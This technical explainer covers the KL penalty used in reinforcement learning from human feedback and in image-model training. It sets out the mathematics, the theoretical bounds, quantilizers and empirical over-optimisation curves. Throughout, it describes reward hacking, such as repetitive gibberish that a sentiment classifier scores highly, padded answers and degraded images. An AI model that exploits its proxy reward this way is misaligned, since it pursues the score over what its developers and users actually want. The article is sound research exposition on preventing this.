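# The KL penalty against reward over-optimisation: why it works, how it fails, and how it is estimated

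## What is the KL penalty, and what is it meant to prevent?

The KL penalty is a term that developers subtract from the reward when they train a generative model by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and it assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. The penalty grows as these probabilities move away from those of the *reference model*, a fixed earlier copy usually taken just before reward training began. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

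Developers want the penalty because the score used in training is nearly always a stand-in for what they really want, such as a helpful answer or a good picture. That quality is the *true reward*, and the number that a program computes in its place, which training maximises, is the *proxy reward*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the program is a second neural network, the reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs or small sets of outputs. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that exploits the gap between the two rewards, and *over-optimisation* is the regime in which more proxy reward brings less true reward. *Over Optimization*, Lambert's chapter in an online textbook on RLHF, distinguishes over-optimisation from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model gets better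 at the proxy even on new prompts, but the proxy doesn't quite measure the true reward.

### Higher scores, worse outputs

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue passages from books, with a reward from a classifier trained on Amazon reviews to rate how positive text was. Without a KL penalty, the model continued quite different passages with the same text, an exclamation mark followed by "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive. A bonus for keeping the output random, which involved no reference model, produced more varied gibberish with the same score.

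Over-optimising a reward can also make generated images worse. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw signs bearing a given text, using a reward that measured how closely the rendered letters matched. Without a KL penalty, accuracy rose from 59% to 93%, but an automatic image-quality score on a separate set of prompts fell from 4.07 to 3.66. With a well-tuned penalty, accuracy reached 92% and quality stayed at 4.06, though training took longer. The quality score is also a learned proxy, but the human evaluation in *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) showed a similar trade-off, in which a text-legibility reward improved the match to the prompt and worsened the aesthetics.

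The sentiment classifier misjudged gibberish, whereas the text checker could be right about every letter but did not assess the rest of the image. Rewards meant to assess the whole image also miss some flaws. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found that training on a popular human-preference score led to over-saturated, unrealistic images. They then tested the score on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible defects such as distorted objects. It ranked the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance.

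### KL divergence, term by term

Write p(y) for the probability that the policy gives to an output y, and q(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to it, both for the same prompt. The KL divergence is then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · ln[ p(y) / q(y) ]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the factor by which training has made an output more or less likely. The logarithm turns that factor into a positive number for outputs that have become likelier and a negative one for those that have become rarer. Multiplying by p(y) and adding up gives the average log ratio over the policy's own outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*.

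Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and training has moved the policy towards a padded one that the reward model happens to like:

| Answer | Reference q | Policy p | ln(p/q) | p · ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.916 | −0.183 |
| Longer and correct | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.693 | −0.139 |
| Padded | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.792 | 1.075 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.753 nats |

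Single terms can be negative. The total cannot, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The order of the two distributions matters. KL(q ‖ p), which averages over the reference model's answers instead, is 0.556 nats for the same table. For this reason, as Lambert points out in *Regularization*, KL is not a true distance, although practitioners often say "KL distance". The usual penalty puts the policy first, which the literature calls reverse KL.

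That direction of the divergence treats new outputs and lost outputs very differently. If the policy ever gives an answer to which the reference model assigns probability zero, the ratio's denominator is zero and the divergence is infinite. Dropping an answer that the reference model gives does not make it infinite. In the example, a policy that always gave the padded answer would have dropped two answers that made up 90% of the reference model's output, and the divergence would be ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. With the order reversed, the divergence for the same policy would be infinite.

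The KL penalty is rarely infinite for text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models usually give every token (a word or piece of a word) some probability above zero, though the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small. The penalty therefore strongly discourages text that is very unlikely under the reference model, but seldom rules it out. If the reference model gives a token a one-in-a-million chance and the policy produces it with near certainty, that token adds about 13.8 nats to the KL divergence.

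A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log ratio for an answer is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. Small shifts add up over a long answer. In one of their tasks, Ziegler's group allowed about 10 nats for a continuation of 24 tokens, or 0.42 nats per token. At that rate, a typical token was about one and a half times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, and the whole continuation was about 22,000 times as likely.

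### The penalised objective

Training with the penalty maximises

expected proxy reward − β · KL(p ‖ q)

averaged over prompts. The penalty coefficient β (beta) sets how much reward one nat costs. In practice nobody needs to list all possible outputs to apply it. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β · ln[p(y)/q(y)] from the reward of each sampled output, and the average of that quantity over the policy's samples is the KL term.

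Suppose the reward model gives 1 to each correct answer in the table and 2 to the padded one. The average reward is then 1.1 for the reference model and 1.6 for the trained policy, a gain of 0.5 for a KL divergence of 0.753 nats. This change improves the penalised objective only if β is below about 0.66. The optimal policy reweights the reference distribution by exp(reward/β), which is called the exponential tilt. At β = 1, it raises the padded answer from 10% to about 23% of outputs. At β = 0.1, it gives the padded answer more than 99.9% of the time. A small β therefore lets the policy follow the reward model, including its faults, while a very large one keeps the policy so close to the reference that it learns little even from the sound part of the reward.

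Values of β from different projects are hard to compare because the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward. If every reward is ten times larger, β must also be ten times larger to have the same effect.

The simplest practice is to fix β for the whole run. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. But runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different values of KL, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β during training to stay near it. The target was 6 nats when training for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. At each update, their controller subtracts the target KL from the measured KL, divides the difference by the target, limits the result to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by one plus a tenth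 of that number. With a target of 10 nats, β rises by 2% if the measured KL is 15 nats and falls by 1% if it is 9 nats.

A hard KL budget replaces the penalty with a limit. The policy maximises the expected proxy reward subject to KL(p ‖ q) ≤ B, where B is the maximum KL allowed per output or episode. In theory, the optimal policy has the same exponential form as under the penalty, with β set to the value that makes the KL equal B. The developer therefore knows the KL limit in advance and β follows from it, whereas with a fixed β the final KL emerges from training. The adaptive controller differs from a budget because it can overshoot its target for many updates. It also lowers β when KL is *below* target, which pushes the policy further from the reference, while a hard limit adds no such pressure when KL is below B.

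### Where the penalty came from

The idea is older than large language models. In KL control, a branch of control theory, an agent maximises its reward while staying close to a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied this in *Sequence Tutor* to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on 30,000 songs, froze a copy, and trained the original further with a reward built from textbook rules of melody. Their objective was the reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from the frozen copy. This is equivalent to the modern objective, with c in place of β.

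The main variants worked well on melodies. In the original network's output, 63% of notes were in excessively repeated runs, and further training cut that to almost nothing. A comparison network trained on the rules alone, with nothing to keep it close to the frozen copy, drifted until its notes were about as probable under the original network as randomly chosen ones. When the group trained a model to generate drug-like molecules, they noticed that it could exploit the reward by writing "N" over and over, or an endless chain of carbon atoms. They added extra penalties to the reward to prevent this, so even the earliest work did not rely on the KL penalty alone.

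*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a doctoral thesis, traces a line from this work to Ziegler and colleagues, who applied the penalty to GPT-2 and learned the reward from human choices. They used the penalty to keep the output varied and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. When the task was to write in a given style, the penalty also defined part of the goal, because labellers judged only the style and the researchers relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic.

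An accident during that project showed the separate effects of the reward and the KL penalty. A coding error flipped the sign of both, and the resulting model optimised for the worst-rated text while still writing fluently. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the opening passage. Staying close to the reference model kept the language natural but did not correct the reversed reward.

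Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the same penalty for summaries of Reddit posts, with a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries as the reference. They also varied β to control how strongly the model was optimised. Human judges found that light optimisation improved the summaries but much stronger optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

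*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, applied the same method to general instructions. It used a KL penalty at every token, with the stated purpose of mitigating over-optimisation of the reward model. Models trained this way still regressed on some public language benchmarks, so the team also tried an extra term that rewards the policy for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text. According to Lambert, a KL penalty on generated samples was still the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026.

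### What different generators allow one to compute

The formula needs p(y) and q(y), which not every generator provides. Whether a model provides them depends more on how it produces its output than on whether the output is text or an image.

The KL penalty is easier to estimate for models that generate token by token. The probability of a finished answer is the product of its token probabilities, which both the policy and the reference model compute anyway, so the log ratio for each sample is exact. The average over all possible answers still has to be estimated from samples. Some image generators also work this way, including Janus-Pro, the model that Hong and colleagues trained, which builds a picture out of tokens.

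Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it over many steps. When each step includes some fresh randomness, the model gives a Gaussian (a bell curve) for the next, slightly cleaner image. The probability of the finished image is impractical to compute, because it requires adding up the probabilities of every sequence of steps that could lead to it. Developers therefore use the KL divergence at each step instead. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), the objective is the reward of the final image minus β times the sum of these divergences. When the two models use the same amount of noise, each divergence is the squared distance between their predicted means, divided by twice the variance.

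Flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models and now common in image generation, normally take deterministic steps, so the step probabilities take a lot of compute to calculate. Liu and colleagues avoided this by replacing the deterministic sampler with a random one that, in theory, has the same distribution of images at every stage. The KL formula for each step then applies.

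A one-step generator turns a random vector into a finished image in a single pass, with no token probabilities and no random intermediate steps. It is an *implicit generator*, meaning we can draw any number of samples from it but can't compute their probabilities, so there is no log ratio to put into the penalty.

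## Why does staying close to the reference model limit reward hacking?

Most of the mathematical case for the KL penalty depends on one inequality. The inequality involves only the probability distributions of the policy and the reference model, so it holds even for one-step generators, whose KL nobody can compute. Its derivation also gives the best possible policy under the penalty. Another common argument, that reward models are accurate only near their training data, is informal and would need further assumptions to prove.

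### The best policy is a reweighted reference model

Fix one prompt and write r(y) for the proxy reward of an output y. The penalised objective is

J(p) = Σ p(y) · r(y) − β · KL(p ‖ q)

Written out in full, with a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to one, the exponential tilt is

t(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ q(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β · ln[t(y)/q(y)] + β · ln Z. Put that into the objective and the reference probabilities cancel, leaving

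J(p) = β · ln Z − β · KL(p ‖ t)

The policy p appears only in the last term, which is zero when p equals the tilt t and negative otherwise. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as minimising the policy's KL divergence from the tilt. This differs from the divergence in the penalty, which is measured from the reference model.

In the earlier example, the two correct answers earned a reward of 1 and the padded one a reward of 2. At β = 1, Z is about 3.19, so the maximum value of the objective is ln 3.19, or 1.16. The unchanged reference model scores 1.10. The policy that gives the padded answer 60% of the time scores 0.85, which is 0.31 below the maximum, and this gap is exactly the policy's KL divergence from the tilt.

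*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and lists the assumptions: β is positive, rewards have an upper limit (which keeps Z finite), and the policy only produces outputs that the reference model could also produce. Fan notes that practical training algorithms may not reach this optimum. They adjust a neural network's weights in finitely many noisy steps.

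The penalty suppresses exploits that are very unlikely under the reference model, but does little about those that are merely uncommon. Under the optimal policy, the odds of an exploit against a good answer are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(reward difference/β). If the exploit scores 5 points more and β is 0.1, the factor is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. If the exploit is gibberish that the reference model would write 10³⁰ times less often than the good answer, the optimal policy writes it only about once for every 200 million good answers. But if the exploit is padding that the reference model already produces 10% of the time, the optimal policy produces it almost always, as in the earlier example.

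### The reward as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update, which multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of new evidence and renormalises to get a posterior. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and the tilted distribution is the posterior.

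This is literally true in one case in their appendix, where the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1. The tilt is then the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. One could sample from it by drawing texts from the reference model and keeping each with the probability that it is inoffensive. With β = 0.1, each text would have to pass this random test ten times in a row.

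This reading explains why the penalty preserves fluency and variety. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. They also cite methods that work about as well by minimising a divergence from a target distribution, without using reinforcement learning. They conclude that KL-penalised reinforcement learning succeeds because of the divergence rather than the reward maximisation.

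The Bayesian reading doesn't fully explain how the KL penalty protects against reward hacking, because it treats the reward model's scores as reliable evidence. If the reward model overrates padding, the correct posterior contains more padding. A small β amounts to strong confidence in the reward model, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate. The Bayesian reading doesn't determine how much confidence is right, and the paper acknowledges that it offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

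### How common can a rare output become?

Since KL(p ‖ t) is never negative, no policy can score more than β · ln Z. The algebra never used the fact that r was a reward, so any function f can take its place. With β = 1 this gives, for every policy p,

average of f under p ≤ KL(p ‖ q) + ln(average of exp(f) under q)

The entropy inequality, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) call it in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, limits how much the policy's average of any quantity can differ from what the reference model would lead one to expect.

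Suppose the reference model does something bad with probability p₀, and the policy's KL divergence is K nats. Let f equal ln(1/p₀) on the bad outputs and zero on all others. Under the reference model, the average of exp(f) is p₀ · (1/p₀) + (1 − p₀), which is less than 2. The inequality then becomes

probability of something bad under the policy ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p₀)

If the reference model produces a bad output one time in a million, ln(1/p₀) is 13.8. The policy then produces bad outputs at most 12% of the time at a KL divergence of 1 nat, and at most 77% at 10 nats. These limits are close to the true worst case. A policy can reach about 9.5% at 1 nat and 76% at 10 nats by raising the probability of every bad output by one factor and lowering that of every other output by another.

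This guarantee is real but weak. Ziegler's group used a KL target of ten nats for continuations of just 24 tokens, and even much smaller divergences leave plenty of room for reward hacking. Raising a one-in-a-million output to 1% of all outputs makes it ten thousand times as common, but adds only about 0.08 nats to the KL. KL weights each log ratio by the policy's own probability, so a huge ratio on a small share of outputs adds little.

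The guarantee also depends on whether K is measured on each prompt or averaged over prompts. Developers usually track the average, which limits how often bad outputs occur across all prompts together. But an average of 1 nat could mean 100 nats on 1% of prompts and zero on the rest. On that 1%, the policy could always produce an output that the reference model would produce one time in a million.

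### Stronger guarantees from capping the ratio

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It can only return an output it drew, so it can make no output more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probabilities, assuming that no two outputs have the same reward. For an output y, let q(y) be its probability under the reference model, F the probability that one draw scores no higher than y, and G the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ, which can't exceed n · q(y) because F − G = q(y).

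They also corrected many earlier papers that had treated ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, when it is only an upper bound. For instance, if the reference model has only two outputs, both equally likely, the true KL never exceeds ln 2, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to include a repeat. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the upper bound to cases that include tied rewards and continuous outputs.

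With these formulas one can compare the two kinds of guarantee at the same KL, again for an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model:

| Draws (n) | KL at most | Limit from KL alone | Limit for best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.96 nats | 12% | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 48% | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 nats | 77% | 6% |

Two policies can thus have the same KL and very different worst cases. The optimal policy, which is the exact tilt, falls between them. It can multiply an output's probability by at most exp[(highest reward − average reward under the reference)/β], a cap that grows exponentially in 1/β. If the highest reward is 1 point above the average and β = 0.1, the cap is a factor of about 22,000.

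Jessica Taylor's *quantilizers*, proposed in 2016, have the cap built into their definition. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the possible actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top 10% of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as under the base distribution. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by Taylor's employer at the time, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the expected cost is therefore at most ten times that of following the base distribution. This holds for any non-negative cost, including costs nobody thought of. The KL divergence of a 0.1-quantilizer is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. For an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution, the quantilizer's bound is one in 100,000, while the bound for an arbitrary policy at 2.3 nats is 22%.

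MIRI also noted that the guarantee is only as good as the base distribution and that quantilizers do badly in repeated decisions. Two successive choices by a 0.1-quantilizer can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, and each further choice can multiply that factor by 10. For a language model, a cap on how much each token's probability can increase is therefore far weaker than the same cap on the whole answer.

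The experimental evidence for quantilizers is mixed. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested them in three simple simulated games with faulty proxy rewards. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for how far it leaned forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers, which learned from the human demonstrations that the proxy ranked highest, earned more true reward than the reinforcement learning agents in all three games. But an agent that imitated all the demonstrations did somewhat better than the quantilizers in two of them, including the only one where the theory gave a guarantee. The quantilizers tested were approximations trained on samples, so the proofs did not strictly apply to them.

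### A limit on how much reward KL can buy

The entropy inequality also limits how far the average reward can rise. Let μ be the average reward under the reference model, and suppose the rewards around it have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. In symbols, the average of exp[s · (r − μ)] under the reference model must be at most exp(s²σ²/2) for every number s. Set f = s · (r − μ) for a positive s and divide the inequality by s. The result is

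gain in average reward ≤ K/s + s · σ²/2

This holds for every positive s, so one may choose the value that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2K)/σ. Then

gain in average reward ≤ σ · √(2K)

A KL of one nat allows a gain of at most 1.4σ, ten nats allow 4.5σ, and a hundred allow 14σ, so doubling the limit takes four times the KL. If the rewards are exactly Gaussian, the tilt reaches the limit. It shifts the whole distribution up by σ²/β, with a KL of σ²/(2β²), so with σ = 1 and β = 0.1, a gain of 10 requires 50 nats. Best-of-n also comes close to the limit. With 1,000 draws the limit is 3.44σ, and the best of 1,000 Gaussian draws averages 3.24σ.

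Mroueh stresses that the limit depends only on the tails of the reward under the reference model, so a better training algorithm can't exceed it. For a reward that always lies between −M and M, the same formula holds with M in place of σ. Most learned reward models have no fixed range, so the condition on the tails matters. If the tails decay only exponentially, the limit gains an extra term proportional to K. If they are heavier still, the bound can fail altogether, and a policy may get very high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model.

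By itself, a limit on *proxy* reward is no protection, since the aim is to raise the reward. The protection comes from applying the same inequality to other quantities. Applied to the true reward with its sign reversed, it limits the damage: if the true reward has Gaussian-like tails of scale σ under the reference model, K nats can lower its average by at most σ · √(2K). Applied to the proxy's error, meaning proxy minus true reward, it limits how much the policy can gain by seeking out the proxy's mistakes. If the error has scale σₑ, then

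gain in true reward ≥ gain in proxy reward − σₑ · √(2K)

If a policy extracts the full proxy gain of σ · √(2K), and the errors are less widely spread than the proxy rewards (σₑ < σ), then its true reward is above the reference model's at every KL. Over-optimisation could undo the whole gain only if the errors had heavier tails or were as widely spread as the proxy rewards, or if the policy gained less proxy reward than its KL would allow. Experiments do find true reward falling at high KL, so at least one of the assumptions behind this result often fails. A developer who can measure true quality can estimate σₑ from the reference model's outputs, but checking for heavy tails requires outputs so rare that an ordinary sample would probably contain none.

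### The penalty as protection against a wrong reward

A more direct argument treats the true reward as unknown. Suppose it equals the proxy minus an error Δ(y), which is positive where the proxy overrates an output and negative where it underrates one. Put f = Δ/β into the entropy inequality. If the errors satisfy

Σ q(y) · exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1

then the logarithm on the right-hand side is zero or negative, and the policy's average error is at most β · KL(p ‖ q). Its average true reward is therefore at least the average proxy reward minus β · KL(p ‖ q), which is exactly the penalised objective. In other words, a developer who maximises the penalised objective is raising a floor under the true reward, and the floor holds for every error in this set.

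*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives the set and shows that no higher floor is possible. The worst error in the set is Δ(y) = β · ln[p(y)/q(y)], which lowers the reward most for the outputs whose probability training has raised by the largest factor. Training can be pictured as a game against an opponent who sees the policy and then alters the reward within the set. Against the optimal policy, the opponent's best move gives all outputs the same reward. In the three-answer example at β = 1, it lowers the padded answer's reward from 2 to 1.16 and raises the reward of each correct answer from 1 to 1.16.

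Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved for a wide class of penalties that the policy that is best under the penalty is also best, without any penalty, for some worst-case reward. Their KL example used a uniform distribution as the reference. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) works in the other direction, deriving familiar penalties from a set of possible rewards.

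How much protection this gives depends on which errors lie outside the set. Each term of the sum is at most 1, so the set excludes any case in which the proxy overrates an output y by more than β · ln(1/q(y)). This limit is tightest for outputs the reference model already produces often, so the protection is weakest against exploits that are already common. At β = 0.1, the limit is 1.38 points for a one-in-a-million output but only 0.23 for an output that the reference model produces 10% of the time.

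The set also excludes a proxy that overrates some outputs and is right about all the others. Averaged over the reference model's outputs, the errors in the set are never positive, so overrating in one place requires underrating in another. One can repair this by lowering the floor by

β · ln[Σ q(y) · exp(Δ(y)/β)]

after which it holds for any error at all. The correction is sometimes tiny and sometimes ruinous. Suppose β is 0.1 and the proxy is wrong only about a one-in-a-million exploit. If it overrates the exploit by 1 point, the floor drops by 0.002. If it overrates the exploit by 2 points, the floor drops by 0.62, and from there on almost every further point of error lowers it by a full point. A larger β raises the threshold at which this happens, but it also leaves the policy with less to gain from the proxy.

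The floor also doesn't guarantee an improvement over the reference model, because Brekelmans and colleagues compare the altered reward with the value of the penalised objective, not with what the reference model would have earned. Suppose, in the three-answer example, that the padded answer is really worth 0 and the correct ones 2.24, an error that lies inside the set. The optimal policy at β = 1 then averages 1.72, which is above the floor of 1.16 but below the 2.02 that the unchanged reference model would have averaged.

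### Are reward models accurate near the reference model?

Practitioners often give a simpler defence of the penalty. A reward model learns from people's judgements of a limited range of outputs, often written by the reference model or something like it. Its scores are informative within that range but may not be far outside it, so the policy should stay close to the reference model. Ziegler's group gave a version of this argument, and Korbak and colleagues supply part of its premise by noting that reward models are vulnerable to adversarial examples (inputs that make a network give badly wrong answers), which policies trained against them can exploit.

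The argument is plausible, but proving it would require several more assumptions. One is that the comparisons used to train the reward model come from a distribution close to the reference model's, since KL measures distance from the reference model and not from the reward model's training data. If people judged outputs from a different model, a policy could stay close to the reference and still produce outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on.

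Good average accuracy would not be enough either. Suppose the proxy never underrates an output, and its average error under the reference model is 1% of the largest possible error. The rare-event calculation then applies with 1% in place of p₀. At 1 nat, the policy's average error could reach 37% of the maximum, and above about 4.6 nats the bound rules nothing out. The usual check on a reward model, a test on held-out comparisons, measures only this kind of average accuracy. A useful theorem about KL must also control the error's tails, as the gain bound does with σₑ.

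Weaker assumptions are enough to limit reward hacking when the policy's probability ratio to the reference model is capped. Carey restates a theorem of Taylor's in which the true reward is the proxy minus a hidden loss that is never negative. If the hidden loss averages at most k under the demonstrations, then a 0.1-quantilizer's true reward falls short of its proxy reward by at most 10k on average. This nearly formalises the informal argument, since its only assumption about the size of the errors is that the proxy is accurate on average near the training data. But the bound relies on the quantilizer's ratio being capped at ten, and limiting KL alone does not cap the ratio. Carey also shows that the guarantee disappears if the hidden part of the reward can be arbitrarily large in both directions.

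Aouad and colleagues take a different route and ask how much true reward a given amount of comparison data can support. In their model, every response has an independent Gaussian true reward with standard deviation σ, and the data consist of M comparisons. Only a fraction a of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. Nothing in the data bears on a response that appears in no comparison, so the average gain in true reward is at most

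σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2aM)})

Their largest experimental dataset had 300,000 comparisons spread over 1,000 prompts. If each response is relevant to just one of these prompts, the second term is ln 601, or 6.4 nats. KL beyond this threshold would not raise the ceiling on true reward, and because of the logarithm, ten times as much data would raise the threshold by only 2.3 nats. The independence assumption is strong, since real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones. The result is also a ceiling on the benefit, so it doesn't limit the harm a policy could do by going further.

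## How does true reward change as KL grows?

The square-root bound caps the reward a policy can gain at a given KL, but it doesn't predict how much a real policy gains. In most experiments, true reward rises with KL at first, peaks and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps climbing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this curve carefully, and several later studies copy its design.

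### A reward model in place of people

Tracing the curve with human judges would be very expensive, because the effects are small and every point needs fresh judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT project, and defined its score as the true reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against these proxies, using best-of-n and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and tracked the proxy and gold scores. Only one set of PPO runs had a KL penalty.

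This makes true reward easy to measure, but the gold model is itself a neural network and makes mistakes. One of the paper's sample questions is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, a small proxy ranked "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 30,000, the proxy preferred an answer about potholes, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the correct answer. The gold model and the proxies also share the GPT-3 architecture, so they may share some errors. A policy that exploits a shared error raises both scores, so the experiment can't detect it, and the harm could be greater if people judged the answers.

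### Two fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and shift the gold score so that the initial policy averages zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted their data:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − γ · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − γ · ln d)

The constants α and γ depend on the proxy. (The paper writes β for the second constant, which would be confusing next to the penalty coefficient.) Roughly, α is the rate at which optimisation pays off early on, and γ is the rate at which the proxy's errors eat into the gain. A little calculus gives the peak of each curve and the point where the whole gain has gone:

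| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2γ) | exp(α/γ − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4γ) | γ · exp(α/γ − 1) |
| d where the gain is back to zero | α/γ | exp(α/γ) |
| KL at zero gain ÷ KL at the peak | 4 | 7.4 |

One caption in the paper gives α/(2γ) as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is the position of the peak and not its height.

Suppose the gold score peaks at the best of 32 draws, where the KL is about 2.5 nats. Under the formula, the score then falls back to zero at 10 nats, or about 60,000 draws. With more draws than that, the selected answer would be worse, on average, than the first draw. If a better proxy halves γ and leaves α unchanged, the peak becomes twice as high and occurs at four times the KL.

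The best-of-n formula was chosen using data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the scores well in an experiment that went up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support because it was picked from several candidates partly for how well it extrapolated on data already collected. It also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small KL.

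Larger proxy reward models had a smaller γ under both methods. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, so a larger proxy mostly delayed the decline in gold score and made it less steep. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Only two policy sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence that policy size has little effect on over-optimisation in general.

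Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Independent noise in the proxy would not by itself make the gold score fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise, and the noise accounts for half the proxy's variance, then an answer that scores one point higher on the proxy is on average half a point better. Selecting on this proxy would still raise the gold score on average, but by less than the proxy score.

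### Reinforcement learning spends more KL for the same effect

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as KL grew, but reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n both to improve the score and to over-optimise. For large n, best-of-n's KL grows only as the logarithm of n. In the reinforcement learning runs without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

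Part of the reason is that KL counts every change in the policy, including changes that affect neither reward model's score. A policy that drifts towards one of two equally good synonyms increases its KL without improving its reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a good measure of optimisation within one method but shouldn't be used to compare optimisation across methods. The proxy score worked better for that comparison. The two methods' gold scores looked much more alike when plotted against it, though reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold and eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

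### Does the penalty do more than early stopping?

Gao and colleagues ran one set of experiments with a KL penalty, varying β while keeping the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each. A penalised policy reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL than an unpenalised one, as theory predicts, because the exponential tilt has the highest proxy reward possible for its KL. But the extra proxy reward did not come with a higher gold score, which at a given KL was the same for every β, within measurement error.

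The penalty did make KL level off, so the gold score settled earlier. An unpenalised run stopped at the same KL would have had the same gold score. On this evidence, the penalty only changes where on the curve training ends. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accordingly treats stopping at a KL threshold as an implicit form of KL regularisation, but acknowledges that Korbak and colleagues' formal Bayesian result doesn't cover this case.

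The group mostly used default settings for PPO, and they had seen some evidence that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also implicitly penalises moving away from a *recent* version of the policy. This indirectly slows the growth of KL from the initial model, so even the runs with β = 0 were partly restrained. The group didn't know why this implicit penalty seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit one did.

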